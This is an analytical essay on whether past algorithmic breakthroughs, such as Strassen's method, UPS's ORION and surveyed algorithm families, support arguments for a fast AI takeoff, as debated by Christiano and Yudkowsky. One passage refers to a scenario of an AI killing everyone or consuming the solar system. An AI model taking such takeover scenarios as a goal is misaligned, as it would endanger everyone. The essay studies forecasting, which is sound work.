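# Economically significant algorithmic speed-ups as evidence about fast AI takeoff

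## The claim to be tested

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having large effects on the world to transforming it. People who study the risks of advanced AI have disagreed for well over a decade about how suddenly it will come. Part of the disagreement is about algorithms, the procedures that computers follow. Now and then somebody finds an algorithm that does in minutes what used to take the same computer a day. If such discoveries have often upended large industries, another one might take AI from modestly useful to overwhelmingly powerful with little warning. A sudden takeoff by that route looks less likely if they have rarely had that effect.

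The question took this form in February 2018, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posted a short piece called *Arguments about fast takeoff* on the discussion forum LessWrong, with a link to his longer essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He went through the reasons he had heard for expecting a fast takeoff and explained why none had convinced him. In the short piece, he responded only "why?" to one of these reasons, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, depends on a "secret sauce", some insight that nobody has yet had.

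A commenter offered a more exact version of the idea. People may be solving certain problems "in the wrong complexity class", with methods whose running time grows much faster with problem size than it needs to. Moving to the right class produces a jump in what a computer can do. If the last crucial sub-problem on the way to self-improving AI is one of these, whoever finds the better algorithm would get that jump just when gains in AI lead directly to further gains, leading to a fast takeoff. The takeoff would be faster still if existing hardware could already run the new method at full strength, since nobody would have to wait for chips.

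The commenter wanted a strong precedent to be an algorithm that had moved to a better class and also sped up the problems of its day by something like a hundredfold. Christiano asked for examples and said he knew of none "with significant economic impact". He said his view would probably change a lot if the phenomenon were common. If it had happened even once, his view would shift a bit and he would be at least more sympathetic to fast takeoff. The commenter had no confident answer, but offered one case from unpublished research that was too niche to matter commercially, along with a list of possible examples from memory that other readers were welcome to challenge.

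Christiano's claim is easier to check than most in the takeoff debate. He named a kind of event, said he knew of no economically significant case of it, and said roughly how much he would change his view if cases turned up.

### What "fast" means

Christiano defined takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, no such four-year doubling comes first. "Complete" means that the four years end before the one year begins. Without this requirement, every takeoff would count as slow, because any single year of doubling lies inside some four-year stretch over which output at least doubled.

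An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano's slow takeoff therefore includes several years in which the world economy grows far faster than it ever has, and he expected those years to be chaotic. He pictured a fast takeoff as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of around 30% growth in between.

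Nick Bostrom had earlier defined the speed of takeoff by its duration. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence is fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Readers with these categories in mind objected that Christiano's "slow" takeoff, which might last only a few years, was not slow, and one suggested calling it moderate. Christiano answered a similar complaint by asking whether a takeoff in which the economy doubles in 16 years, then in 8, then 4, then 2, has lasted decades or years. He even expected the last stretch, from machines that beat humans at everything to whatever lies beyond, to take months. His definition depends on what the world is like when very powerful AI arrives. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI has already transformed the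 world by then, while in a fast one the world still looks roughly as it did in 2018.

Christiano's best-known opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disliked the economic framing but was willing to use it. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published a transcript in which Yudkowsky answers *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage. He expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone, so statisticians would never record a phase of 3,000% growth. Still, he said that if an AI consuming the solar system within days counts as the first one-year doubling, he would happily argue that no four-year doubling will precede it. So he and Christiano disagree about whether a four-year doubling will come first.

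### Algorithms, problem size and complexity class

An algorithm is a procedure, exact enough for a machine to follow, that turns an input into an answer. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a computer could read down from the top, which takes up to a million steps. Or it could check the middle name, discard the half of the list that can't contain the target, and repeat. A million halved 20 times is about one, so 20 checks are enough.

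The length of the list is the problem size, usually written *n*. Double it to two million and the first method may need a million extra steps, while the second needs one. That difference in growth is what the 2018 exchange meant, somewhat loosely, by complexity class: reading down the list takes time proportional to *n*, and halving takes time proportional to the logarithm of *n*. (In theoretical computer science the term has a stricter meaning, for sets of problems rather than the running times of particular methods.)

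The benefit of a better class depends on the size of the problem. Suppose an old method needs *n*² steps to process *n* items and a new one needs *n* log *n*, as with crude and good ways of sorting a list. For a thousand items, the old method needs a million steps and the new one about ten thousand, a hundredfold reduction. For a million items, the reduction is about fifty-thousandfold. But the growth rate leaves out the leading constant, a fixed multiplier that reflects how much work each step involves. If each step of the new method takes a hundred times as much work as a step of the old one, the new method is no faster for a thousand items.

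The commenter's case for a jump rests on timing. Hardware improves gradually, so if computers doubled in speed every two years, a hundredfold gain would take about 13 years and everyone could see it coming. A new algorithm can deliver the same gain as soon as someone gets it to run.

### What each side expects

Christiano's case for slow takeoff has two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because worse versions are easier to make. The second is that the slightly worse one would change the world almost as much. He thought this pattern had held very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Part of the reason is financial. If a project can raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone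 to raise half as much for an AI that would merely transform the world, and to collect the profits in the meantime. He also said that technologies that depend on one insight (a "secret sauce") do not seem common, and that AI applications up to then had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked his opponents for their best historical counterexamples.

Christiano took one counterexample seriously. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but almost no technology, so a small change in design apparently made an enormous difference in results. He replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or engineering, whereas AI developers will try to make every version of their systems useful. Their equivalent of a chimpanzee should therefore be far more useful than a chimpanzee. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano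 On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Yudkowsky largely grants the first premise but rejects the second. He argued that a predecessor with 19 of the 20 critical insights does not have 95% of the ability, let alone 95% of the effect on the world. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, the same pile was almost critical and produced next to no power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not prototypes that flew 80% slower. No earlier company had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. On this view, one can always find a forerunner in hindsight, but it may have been close to useless. In his view, somewhere in the space of possible minds a small addition to the design opens up a vast range of new abilities, and the chimpanzee case reflects this rather than a quirk of what evolution was selecting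 for.

People who expect a fast takeoff have different ideas about what AI systems are missing. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page of arguments on the subject, distinguishes a "secret sauce", which is a large conceptual breakthrough, from a "missing gear", which can be minor in itself but is the last thing a system needs in order to work. The page's compiler finds Yudkowsky's writings ambiguous between the two. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reports that MIRI researchers tend to see AGI as more novel and more dependent on new insights than Christiano does, and as something that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is in place. A jump in complexity class could fit either version, since the new algorithm might take decades of theory or one clever rearrangement of a sum. In both cases, the earlier systems could look hopeless until the day the new algorithm appeared.

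### Why old algorithms bear on the question

AI systems are software, and the secret-sauce argument is a prediction about what happens when someone discovers a better way to compute something. People have made such discoveries for as long as there have been computers, in fields where the economic results are now fairly clear. If these discoveries often led to sudden, valuable jumps, we could expect one in AI without a special theory of intelligence, but if such jumps are very rare, anyone who predicts one for AI has to explain why AI should be different.

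In 2018, the research group AI Impacts, to which Christiano's post pointed readers, was already searching more broadly for jumps in technology. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets out the group's method. It defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above its past trend, and it measures the jump by how many years the old trend would have taken to reach the same point. A leap in the ratings of chess programs in 2007, for instance, came to a little over five years. Discontinuities of more than about ten years seemed to be rare. The group had not finished its investigation, but it had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. The large ones it names are nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes. None of these is an algorithm, which is one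 reason to look at algorithms separately.

AI Impacts also considered the idea that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm, which somebody might find in a single step. The group thought the argument weak because society has invented many simple things, yet discontinuities are rare. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence an unusually simple invention and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause discontinuities. The second condition can be checked against history, and algorithms are a good test case. Many are short enough to write on one page, and copying them costs almost nothing, so nobody has to build factories before using them.

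Christiano's demand for "significant economic impact" matters because a technical measure can jump while economic ones barely change. This can happen when people foresee the gain from a technical advance and spend most of it on getting there. AI Impacts illustrates this with guns. Suppose a gun were a hundred times more useful if its bullets flew just over 500 metres a second than just under. Manufacturers stuck at 100 metres a second would then spend heavily to reach the threshold, up to the point where the faster gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to make. When it arrived, bullet speed would leap, but what buyers got for their money would hardly change. AI Impacts calls the argument theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also works only if people can see the threshold in advance, which may not be possible with an undiscovered algorithm. Even so,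 Christiano's takeoff is measured economically, so an example has to show economic impact as well as a drop in the number of steps, which is a technical measure.

Christiano gave a second reason in 2021, while debating Yudkowsky on whether an industry can overlook a valuable secret. He said that small ideas rarely have big effects without a great deal of further work, and that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that doing much better will take a lot of work. He regarded this as an extremely strong regularity in industries the size of machine learning or semiconductors. A hundredfold speed-up would count against it if it came in a business where firms had been paying good programmers for years to reduce running time, but not if it came in a corner of mathematics that a dozen people care about.

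Yudkowsky objects to reasoning from typical technologies. He complained that *Takeoff speeds* treats smooth progress as the default without defending its choice of comparison, and that it explains away each case that was not smooth. He answered Christiano's request for examples with humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, the Wright brothers and, from AI, the Go program AlphaGo, the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 and the Transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. Only the AI examples are algorithms, and he did not claim that any of them involved the change of complexity class that the 2018 commenter had in mind. He also thinks that self-improvement could make a takeoff fast without such a change. Finding no algorithmic precedents would therefore weaken his position less than finding many would weaken Christiano's. Christiano had said that a long list would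 change his mind, but not how large an economic impact is significant or how many cases would make the phenomenon common.

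## Criteria for counting an example

Christiano's request was open enough that people could interpret it differently. One person might offer an algorithm with an elegant proof that nobody has ever run, and another a program that saved a company a lot of money without computing anything faster. Five criteria, most of them implicit in the 2018 exchange, determine whether such cases count. The algorithm's running time should grow more slowly with problem size in practice. It should solve typical problems about a hundred times faster. The gain should come from one identifiable advance, depart from the earlier trend, and soon lead to large economic effects.

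It makes sense to apply the technical criteria first, because a judge can often settle them from published running times, while the economic criterion takes more investigation. A case that fails one criterion should still be judged on the rest. Readers who would accept a thirtyfold gain, or a gain spread over several papers, can recount the cases only if each has a verdict on every criterion.

### Growth with problem size

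Computer scientists usually rate an algorithm by its worst-case running time, meaning its time on the slowest input of a given size. Sherry and Thompson do the same in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an early draft of an MIT survey of algorithms. They explain that the worst case requires no assumptions about which inputs people have and is the measure researchers most often report.

Users care about the running time on their own inputs, which can be very different from the worst case. Quicksort, a sorting method from around 1960, needs time proportional to *n*² on some lists of *n* items, so its worst case is no better than that of the crudest methods. On nearly all lists it needs only time proportional to *n* log *n*, and programmers have relied on it for decades. Other algorithms have an excellent worst case but few users. In 2002, three computer scientists in India found the first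 method guaranteed to tell whether a number is prime in a time that grows only as a power of its number of digits. Encryption software needs large primes, but its programmers kept using older randomized tests, which are much faster and almost never wrong.

For this reason the commenter wanted an improvement in the "empirical average" class. A judge can check for one by running the old and new methods on problems of increasing size and seeing whether the gap widens. The result depends on the choice of problems, though, which the old method may have influenced. People tend to pose problems their software can handle and drop or simplify the rest, so a collection of real problems can make the old method look better than it was.

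The criterion also excludes any method that is a hundred times faster at every problem size, even though its first users would get the same jump in speed. It is worth keeping because the commenter's argument was about growth rates, and a constant-factor gain stays at a hundred however large the problems become. Readers who care only about how sudden the first gain was can ignore this criterion.

### A hundredfold gain on typical problems

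Sherry and Thompson calculate that better algorithms for cycle detection, the task of finding loops, have brought a 16-fold gain on problems of size 100 and a roughly 4-million-fold gain on problems of size 100 million. Whether such an algorithm counts as an example can therefore depend on the problem size chosen.

Anyone judging an example has to fix the problem size before measuring the speed-up. The fair choice is a typical problem of the size and kind that people were solving just before the new algorithm appeared. Today's problems would exaggerate the speed-up, because people usually move on to larger ones once they have a faster method.

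Matrix multiplication shows how far a famous improvement can fall short. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns in the usual way takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969, the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to use fewer. If each matrix is cut into quarters, the usual method multiplies eight pairs of quarters. Strassen found a way to combine the quarters that needs only seven multiplications, but some extra additions. Since the quarters are themselves matrices, the same method can be used to multiply them, and then their quarters.

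Each round of cutting halves the number of rows and reduces the multiplications by a factor of 8/7. A matrix with *n* rows allows log₂ *n* rounds, so the total gain is at most

(8/7)^(log₂ *n*) = *n*^(log₂ 8/7) ≈ *n*^0.193.

The speed-up is at most a factor of 3.8 for a matrix with 1,000 rows and 14 for one with 1,000,000 rows. A hundredfold speed-up would require about 24 billion rows. Typical matrices in 1969 were far smaller. A matrix with 1,000 rows has a million entries, more than most computers of the time could hold in main memory. For a matrix with 100 rows, the speed-up is at most a factor of 2.4.

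Even these figures overstate the gain, because they omit the extra additions. On small matrices the additions take longer than the multiplication they save, so programmers stop dividing the matrix once the blocks are small and multiply those blocks in the usual way. If they stop at blocks of about 64 rows, a matrix with 1,000 rows goes through four rounds and the gain falls to a factor of 1.7. Strassen's method fails this criterion by a wide margin, and the commenter had ruled it out in advance. Later methods have better growth rates, but their leading constants are huge. Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors.

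The criterion is too strict for algorithms that replace a very slow method. Suppose the old method's running time doubles with every extra item, while the new one takes *n*³ steps for *n* items. If the typical problem had 15 items, only because the old method was too slow for larger ones, the old method took about 33,000 steps and the new one takes about 3,400. That tenfold gain is too small to meet the criterion. But on 50 items the new method is about nine billion times faster, which makes an impractical problem easy to solve.

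### One advance

To count as an example, a gain must come from a single discovery, because that is what the secret-sauce argument is about. Ten improvements of 60% each compound to about a hundredfold gain, but anyone following the field would anticipate them.

It isn't always obvious where one advance ends and the next begins. Take the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. As Sherry and Thompson recount, Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a solution that took *n*³ steps. Within two years he had reduced this to *n*², and Shamos had reduced it to *n* log *n*. Kadane got it down to *n* in 1982. For a list of 1,000 numbers, and leaving out constants, the three improvements are worth factors of about 1,000, 100 and 10. Treated as one advance, they make a millionfold gain in five years. Treated separately, two of them reach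 a hundredfold and Kadane's, the one that can't be beaten, does not. (The case fails on other grounds. The problem was new in 1977, so it had no typical instances, no earlier trend and no industry waiting for an answer.)

A reasonable rule is to count an idea together with the first program that makes it work well, and to count later refinements by other people separately. It is a mistake to credit a famous idea with every improvement that accompanied it, because the new program often differs from the old one in many other ways, including better code and better use of memory. The cleanest test is to add only the new idea to the old program and run both versions on the same machine, though for older algorithms a judge will often have to rely on what people wrote at the time.

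### A break from the trend

A hundredfold gain is not surprising in a field that improves that much every few years. AI Impacts accounts for this by measuring gains in years of progress at the field's usual rate.

AI Impacts (2019) describes how the group measures the size of a discontinuity. The group picks a measure and records the best value that it is confident anyone had reached by each date. A researcher then decides what shape the trend has had so far, such as a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year, and when it began. The past rate is the average progress between the first and last points of that period. The group calculates how many years the newest gain would have taken at this rate, then subtracts the years that have actually passed since the previous data point. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example in which a measure has been rising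 by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Computing usually improves by a percentage each year, which calls for logarithms. If performance grows at a yearly rate *g*, then after *y* years it has multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*y*. For the trend alone to deliver a speed-up of *S*, we need (1 + *g*)^*y* = *S*, and taking logarithms gives *y* = ln *S* / ln(1 + *g*). If *t* years have passed since the last data point,

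years of progress = ln *S* / ln(1 + *g*) − *t*.

AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and as large if it equals at least a hundred. The table shows the formula's results for three growth rates, with *t* set to zero.

| Earlier trend | What a 100-fold gain is worth | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | 33 years | 4-fold |
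| 40% a year | 14 years | 29-fold |
| Tripling every year | 4.2 years | 59,000-fold |

The slowest rate is the one Sherry and Thompson report for the median algorithm family (all the algorithms for one stated problem) at a problem size of a million. The middle rate is close to that of hardware that doubles in speed every two years, and the fastest is near estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient. A fourfold gain is therefore a ten-year jump in a field that improves at the slowest rate, but even a thousandfold gain would not be a ten-year jump in AI training.

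Whether a ten-year threshold is fair to fast-moving fields depends on the purpose. If the aim is to find out how often technology departs from its past trend, it is right to require a larger jump in a faster field. But Christiano's definition of slow takeoff uses a four-year doubling of world output, so a jump in AI equal to four years of progress at the previous rate could matter a great deal and still fall well below the threshold. It is safer to record the number of years each jump represents than only whether it passes.

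The size of a jump, in years of progress, also depends on which trend the researcher sees in the data. AI Impacts estimates that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had been hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate was rising. AI Impacts therefore separately marks a jump as robust when a researcher judges that it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

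AI Impacts' method also subtracts elapsed time, so it does not count progress that is merely late. This is a bigger problem for algorithms than for ships. Suppose algorithms for some problem improved by 15% a year, stalled for 33 years, and then became a hundred times faster in an afternoon. AI Impacts would record no discontinuity, because the jump only restores the old trend. That is sensible if the question is whether extrapolating the old trend would have predicted the current speed, but the people using the algorithms would have had no warning of the jump.

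This is close to how algorithms progress. Sherry and Thompson find that algorithms, unlike hardware, improve in large but infrequent steps. They summarise the progress of an algorithm family as a yearly average, by taking the total gain to the power 1/*t* and subtracting one. A family with a single hundredfold gain in 30 years comes out at about 17% a year. Using that average as the earlier trend would make the gain worth 30 years of progress after a 30-year wait, so it would not count as a jump. Using only the years before the gain would give a flat trend, so *g* would be zero and the formula would divide by zero.

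The best solution is to measure the computing time that a typical problem takes on the best hardware and software of the day. This figure falls almost every year as computers improve, so there is a trend to compare with, and the last data point is seldom more than a year or so old. If hardware improves by 40% a year, a hundredfold algorithmic gain counts as a jump of about 13 years, however long the algorithm had gone without improvement. A judge should still note any long stall before the gain, because a reader who follows AI Impacts strictly may want to subtract it.

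### Economic impact

The measures so far are technical, but Christiano's question was about value. AI Impacts distinguishes three kinds of measure. A feature is good to have but far from the whole purpose, a performance proxy comes close to the purpose, and a value proxy comes close to the overall value. The number of steps in an algorithm is a feature, and the group found most of its jumps in features.

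Economic impact can show up as savings, new revenue or a market reaction. Savings are costs a firm would otherwise have paid, and new revenue comes from sales it would otherwise not have made. People tend to exaggerate new revenue by crediting an algorithm with every sale in which it plays a part. Growth Institute's *Why Algorithms Are The Future Of Business Success*, a marketing post, contrasts Google's search algorithm in 2002, which earned half a billion dollars a year, with a later version that makes as much in three days. Billions of people had come online in the meantime, so Google would have earned much more even with the old algorithm.

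Share prices move within hours, so a market reaction is easy to date, but they move only if the news is a surprise. They also reflect the share of the benefit that investors expect one company to keep. If competitors can copy the algorithm, most of the benefit goes to customers and the share price may hardly change. When a university gives an algorithm away, there is no share price to check.

Every claim of impact therefore needs a date and a counterfactual, meaning an estimate of what would have happened without the algorithm. Claims about the routing software at UPS, the American parcel company, show what can go wrong. Sherry and Thompson mention that telematics (sensors that track vehicles) and algorithms save UPS 85 million miles of driving and $2.55 billion a year. The claimed saving is $30 for each mile avoided, and more than half of the company's 2015 net profit of $4.8 billion. Their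 source is a post by Growth Institute, which cites no source.

The $2.55 billion figure probably began as an arithmetic error. *Big Data in Big Companies* (Davenport and Dyché, 2013) reports the same 85 million miles, along with a UPS estimate that it saves $30 million if each driver drives one mile less per day. Somebody seems to have taken this as $30 a mile and multiplied it by 85 million. But UPS has about 55,000 drivers who work 250 days a year, so one mile a day each comes to 13.75 million miles a year. The saving is therefore about $2.20 a mile, which makes 85 million miles worth about $185 million. The trade publication FreightWaves gives a higher UPS estimate of $50 million per daily mile, which would raise the total to about $310 million. By either estimate, the $2.55 billion figure is roughly ten times too high.

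The credit also goes to the wrong software. Davenport and Dyché attribute the 85 million miles to ORION, the company's route-optimisation system. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), written by the people who built ORION, reports that only 268 drivers were using it in 2011. Each would have had to save nearly 1,300 miles per working day to account for the total. The paper attributes the saving to an earlier set of programs, which UPS began to introduce in 2003. These let planners assign parcels to vans electronically and printed labels that told loaders which shelf to use. They were useful, but they mostly computerised a process that had been done on paper.

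UPS's figure of 12.1 million avoided miles for 2012 also depends on what "avoided" means. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, UPS drivers made 1.456 stops per mile that year, up from 1.437 the year before, and the company counted the extra miles they would have driven at the old ratio. This assumes that nothing else would have changed the ratio. But the number of stops also rose by 2.3% that year, and more customers in the same streets mean less driving between them, with or without the software.

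The evidence for ORION itself is much better. Holland and colleagues expected it to save 100 million miles and $300–400 million a year once every driver was using it. A unit that reports to the chief financial officer and had no stake in the project checked these estimates. Yet ORION is a poor precedent for a sudden jump. It finds shorter routes rather than finding the same routes with less computation, and it combines several known methods, one of which dates from 1973. The first version failed in field tests because the routes changed too much from day to day and the maps were inaccurate. UPS tried an improved version with 21 drivers in 2008 but did not reach all 55,000 until 2016. The rollout took 700 people working full time and about six days of preparation per route. By the end of 2015, the system had saved $320 million in total and cost about $295 million. UPS also gained new revenue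 by selling deliveries within a chosen time window, but Holland and colleagues don't say how much.

Delays like this are why the impact must follow soon. If customers, competitors and governments have eight years to adjust, they experience a gradual change, however abrupt the discovery was. Four years from the first working version is a reasonable limit, since it matches the interval in Christiano's definition. The impact must also reach about $1 billion a year in today's money. This bar is deliberately low, at roughly a thousandth of 1% of world output. If few algorithms clear it, their scarcity is stronger evidence than it would be with a higher bar. Both thresholds are arbitrary, so the size and dates of each example's impact matter more than whether it qualifies.

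### Making a new activity possible

The commenter also had in mind a weaker kind of precedent, an advance that makes a whole field viable. Below some level of performance, an activity may not be worth doing, so an algorithm that lifts performance past that level can have an enormous effect even if the speed-up is modest. His example was audio compression, which made many new applications possible once ordinary computers could decode the audio fast enough.

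The measurements so far don't work very well for an algorithm that makes a new activity possible. Nobody did the activity before, so there are no typical instances to time and no costs to save. All the impact is new revenue, or benefits to users that don't appear in anyone's accounts. A judge can instead estimate how long people would have had to wait for hardware fast enough to make the activity possible without the algorithm. If computers double in speed every two years, an algorithm that is ten times faster brings the activity forward by between six and seven years. The algorithm deserves credit only for making the activity possible that much sooner, not for everything people have done with it since.

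In hindsight, it is easy to give an algorithm too much credit. Several things usually have to be in place before an activity takes off, and whichever comes last looks decisive. The missing piece might have been cheap processors, fast networks or a change in the law. If people had been trying to do the same thing with slower methods and giving up because of the computing time, the algorithm was probably what they lacked. If they had to wait several more years after the algorithm appeared, something else was holding them back.

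### The scorecard

An algorithm that passes all five main criteria is the kind of strong precedent the commenter wanted. One that passes only the viability criterion is weaker evidence, because it shows that an algorithm can open up a field but not that typical problems suddenly became a hundred times easier. Where evidence is missing, the verdict is "unclear", which should not count as a failure. The scorecard below works through Strassen's method and ORION as examples. For the trend, it compares Strassen's best possible gain at *n* = 1,000 with hardware improving by 40% a year.

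| Criterion | Passes if | Strassen's method | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Running time grows more slowly with problem size on real inputs | Pass, for large matrices | Unclear: UPS keeps the details secret |
| Speed-up | About 100-fold on typical instances | Fail: at most 3.8-fold at *n* = 1,000 | Fail: better routes, not faster computation |
| Single advance | One idea and its first good implementation account for the gain | Pass | Fail: several known methods and years of refinement |
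| Trend | At least ten years of progress at the earlier rate | Fail: about 4 years | Fail: savings spread over eight years |
| Economic impact | About $1 billion a year within four years, with a counterfactual | Unclear, probably small | Fail: $300–400 million a year, after eight years |
| Viability (weaker) | A new activity becomes worth doing years before hardware alone would have allowed it | Fail | Fail |

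## What surveys of many algorithms found

In 2018 Christiano could think of no examples, and the commenter listed a few from memory. Neither is good evidence of how common such algorithms are. People tend to remember an algorithm if its inventor is famous or if they studied it for an exam. They forget the problems on which nobody made progress, and most have never heard of the methods that matter to crystallographers or oil companies. To estimate how often large speed-ups happen, a researcher needs a list of problems that someone chose for reasons unrelated to speed-ups.

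Expert panels can also generalise too readily from one example. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas better algorithms had brought far larger gains than faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, the published version of their survey, point out that the council's only evidence was software that solves linear optimisation problems. They set out to measure progress across many algorithms instead.

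### How often the growth rate improves

Sherry and Thompson compared the syllabuses of 20 leading computer science departments and chose 11 subfields that most of them teach, from cryptography to robotics. For each subfield they took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s, which gave 57 books because some subfields are too young to have early ones. They included a problem if a textbook discussed it and at least one research paper dealt with it directly, which excluded teaching exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi. This left 113 problems, each with its own algorithm family. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers for the algorithms in each family, and counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it gave exact answers and lowered the worst-case growth rate.

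The average algorithm family improved 1.44 times after its first algorithm, which makes about 160 improvements across the standard problems of computer science, or roughly two a year since 1940. In any given year, a family whose best algorithm took *n*³ steps had a 1.55% chance of getting down to *n*², and a family at *n*² had a 0.5% chance of getting down to *n*.

Sherry and Thompson compare each family's average yearly gain with growth in a standard benchmark of processor speed. The results depend heavily on problem size.

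| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Improvement varied widely around the medians. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one did not.

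The top row is probably the fairest for judging past surprises, because improvements were most frequent in the 1970s, when a thousand items was a more usual problem size than a million. A gain of 6% a year compounds to about 18-fold over fifty years, so the median family did not reach a hundredfold gain. But the gains came in large, infrequent steps, and a single step can give a hundredfold gain, as the move from *n*² to *n* log *n* does at a thousand items. The 14% of families with enormous gains amount to about 15 problems, so examples that pass the technical criteria are not especially rare, at least on paper.

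These figures leave out leading constants, which could make the gains look too large. Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting the steps in the published descriptions of the first and last algorithms, which they could do for 65% of the families. The gains were almost the same with the constants included. Constants may matter more in the other 35%, since complicated algorithms, such as the fast methods for multiplying matrices, can have large constants and are the hardest to count steps for.

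The method understates progress in one way. Sherry and Thompson record no gain when one exponential algorithm replaces another, because both are hopelessly slow on a problem with a thousand items. But going from 2^*n* steps to 1.5^*n* makes a problem with 40 items about 100,000 times faster to solve, and 40 items may have been a typical size for some hard problems.

### Baselines that nobody used

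For Christiano's question, the survey's weakest point is that it counts improvements starting from the first algorithm in each family. That algorithm is often brute force, meaning that it tries every possibility. Brute-force algorithms are easy to write, but few people would run one on a problem of realistic size, so replacing it saves very little computing time.

Sherry and Thompson's own example of a transformed family is the optimal binary search tree. A binary search tree stores items so that each comparison sends the search left or right, and the optimal tree puts popular items where they take the fewest comparisons to find. By their account, the problem took exponential time until 1971, when Donald Knuth published a method that takes *n*³ steps and T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker published one that takes *n* log *n*. But brute force was never practical, since even 20 items can form more than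 six billion different trees, and Edgar Gilbert and Edward Moore of Bell Labs had already published an *n*³ method in 1959 for the version of the problem that Hu and Tucker solved. Compared with that method, Hu and Tucker's is still about 1,500 times faster for 100 items, ignoring constant factors, so the case may well pass the speed-up criterion, though it is hard to name an industry that it affected.

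The same difficulty affects estimates for AI. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), from Thompson's lab at MIT, compares the Transformer with an older type of neural network, the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach modest performance, and 29 times as much to reach better performance. As with textbook algorithms, the gain grows with the size of the task. A summary, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, adds that the same series of models can show exponential progress when measured against one baseline algorithm and none against another.

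Textbook importance is also a poor guide to economic importance. Sherry and Thompson give every algorithm family equal weight, so the maximum subarray problem counts as much as sorting, which computers do constantly. They also require exact answers and look at the worst case, which excludes much of what businesses run, such as software that quickly finds a good delivery route without proving it is the shortest.

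Thompson's group has since studied algorithms that give up some accuracy for speed. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) covers a slightly longer list of 118 problems, only 28 of which had a relevant approximate algorithm with an analysed running time and a known limit on its error. About a fifth of the 118 gained substantially from approximation, while 85–90% had no noticeable speed-up at the problem sizes and error limits the group tried. Most gains were either negligible or enormous, and the enormous ones came mainly from problems whose exact algorithms take exponential time.

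One of these is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. An exact solution for one case with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. For many versions of the problem, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps is guaranteed to find a trip at most 50% longer than the shortest. But a delivery company would accept neither routes 50% too long nor 136 years of processor time. Routing software generally uses rules of thumb that have no guarantee but do much better than 50% in practice. Li and colleagues leave out methods without an analysed error limit, so their speed-up, like the one for search trees, is measured from a method that was never a practical choice at that size.

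Once an algorithm matches the proven minimum number of steps for its problem, nobody can improve its growth rate again. Emily Liu and others in the group compared the textbook families with these minimums, but later papers summarise the result differently. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, say that 64% of the families are already optimal, whereas Li and colleagues say around half. According to the abstract of Liu's thesis on Algorithm Wiki, the group's website, over three-quarters are optimal or very close. On any of these figures, at least about half of the standard problems cannot produce another jump of this kind. Memory use is little more promising, since Rome and colleagues found that nearly 80% of the families had never improved their growth in memory use. A future jump would more likely come from a problem that is not in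 the textbooks, or from people deciding that they can accept a different kind of answer.

### Performance in practice

Researchers can avoid the baseline problem by measuring how well the best programs available each year performed. Grace (2013) did this in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* for MIRI, which wanted to know how quickly an AI might improve once its intelligence depended on algorithms. She gathered competition results, ratings and published benchmarks in areas where progress was easy to measure.

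| Domain | Rate of progress | Part played by hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (can a logical formula be made true?) | 5–15% a year in competitions | Small, since the test machines barely changed |
| Games: chess | About 50 rating points a year for four decades | About half |
| Games: Go | About one stone of handicap a year for three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear; computing power rose 10,000-fold |
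| Physics simulation | Varied by application | About half |
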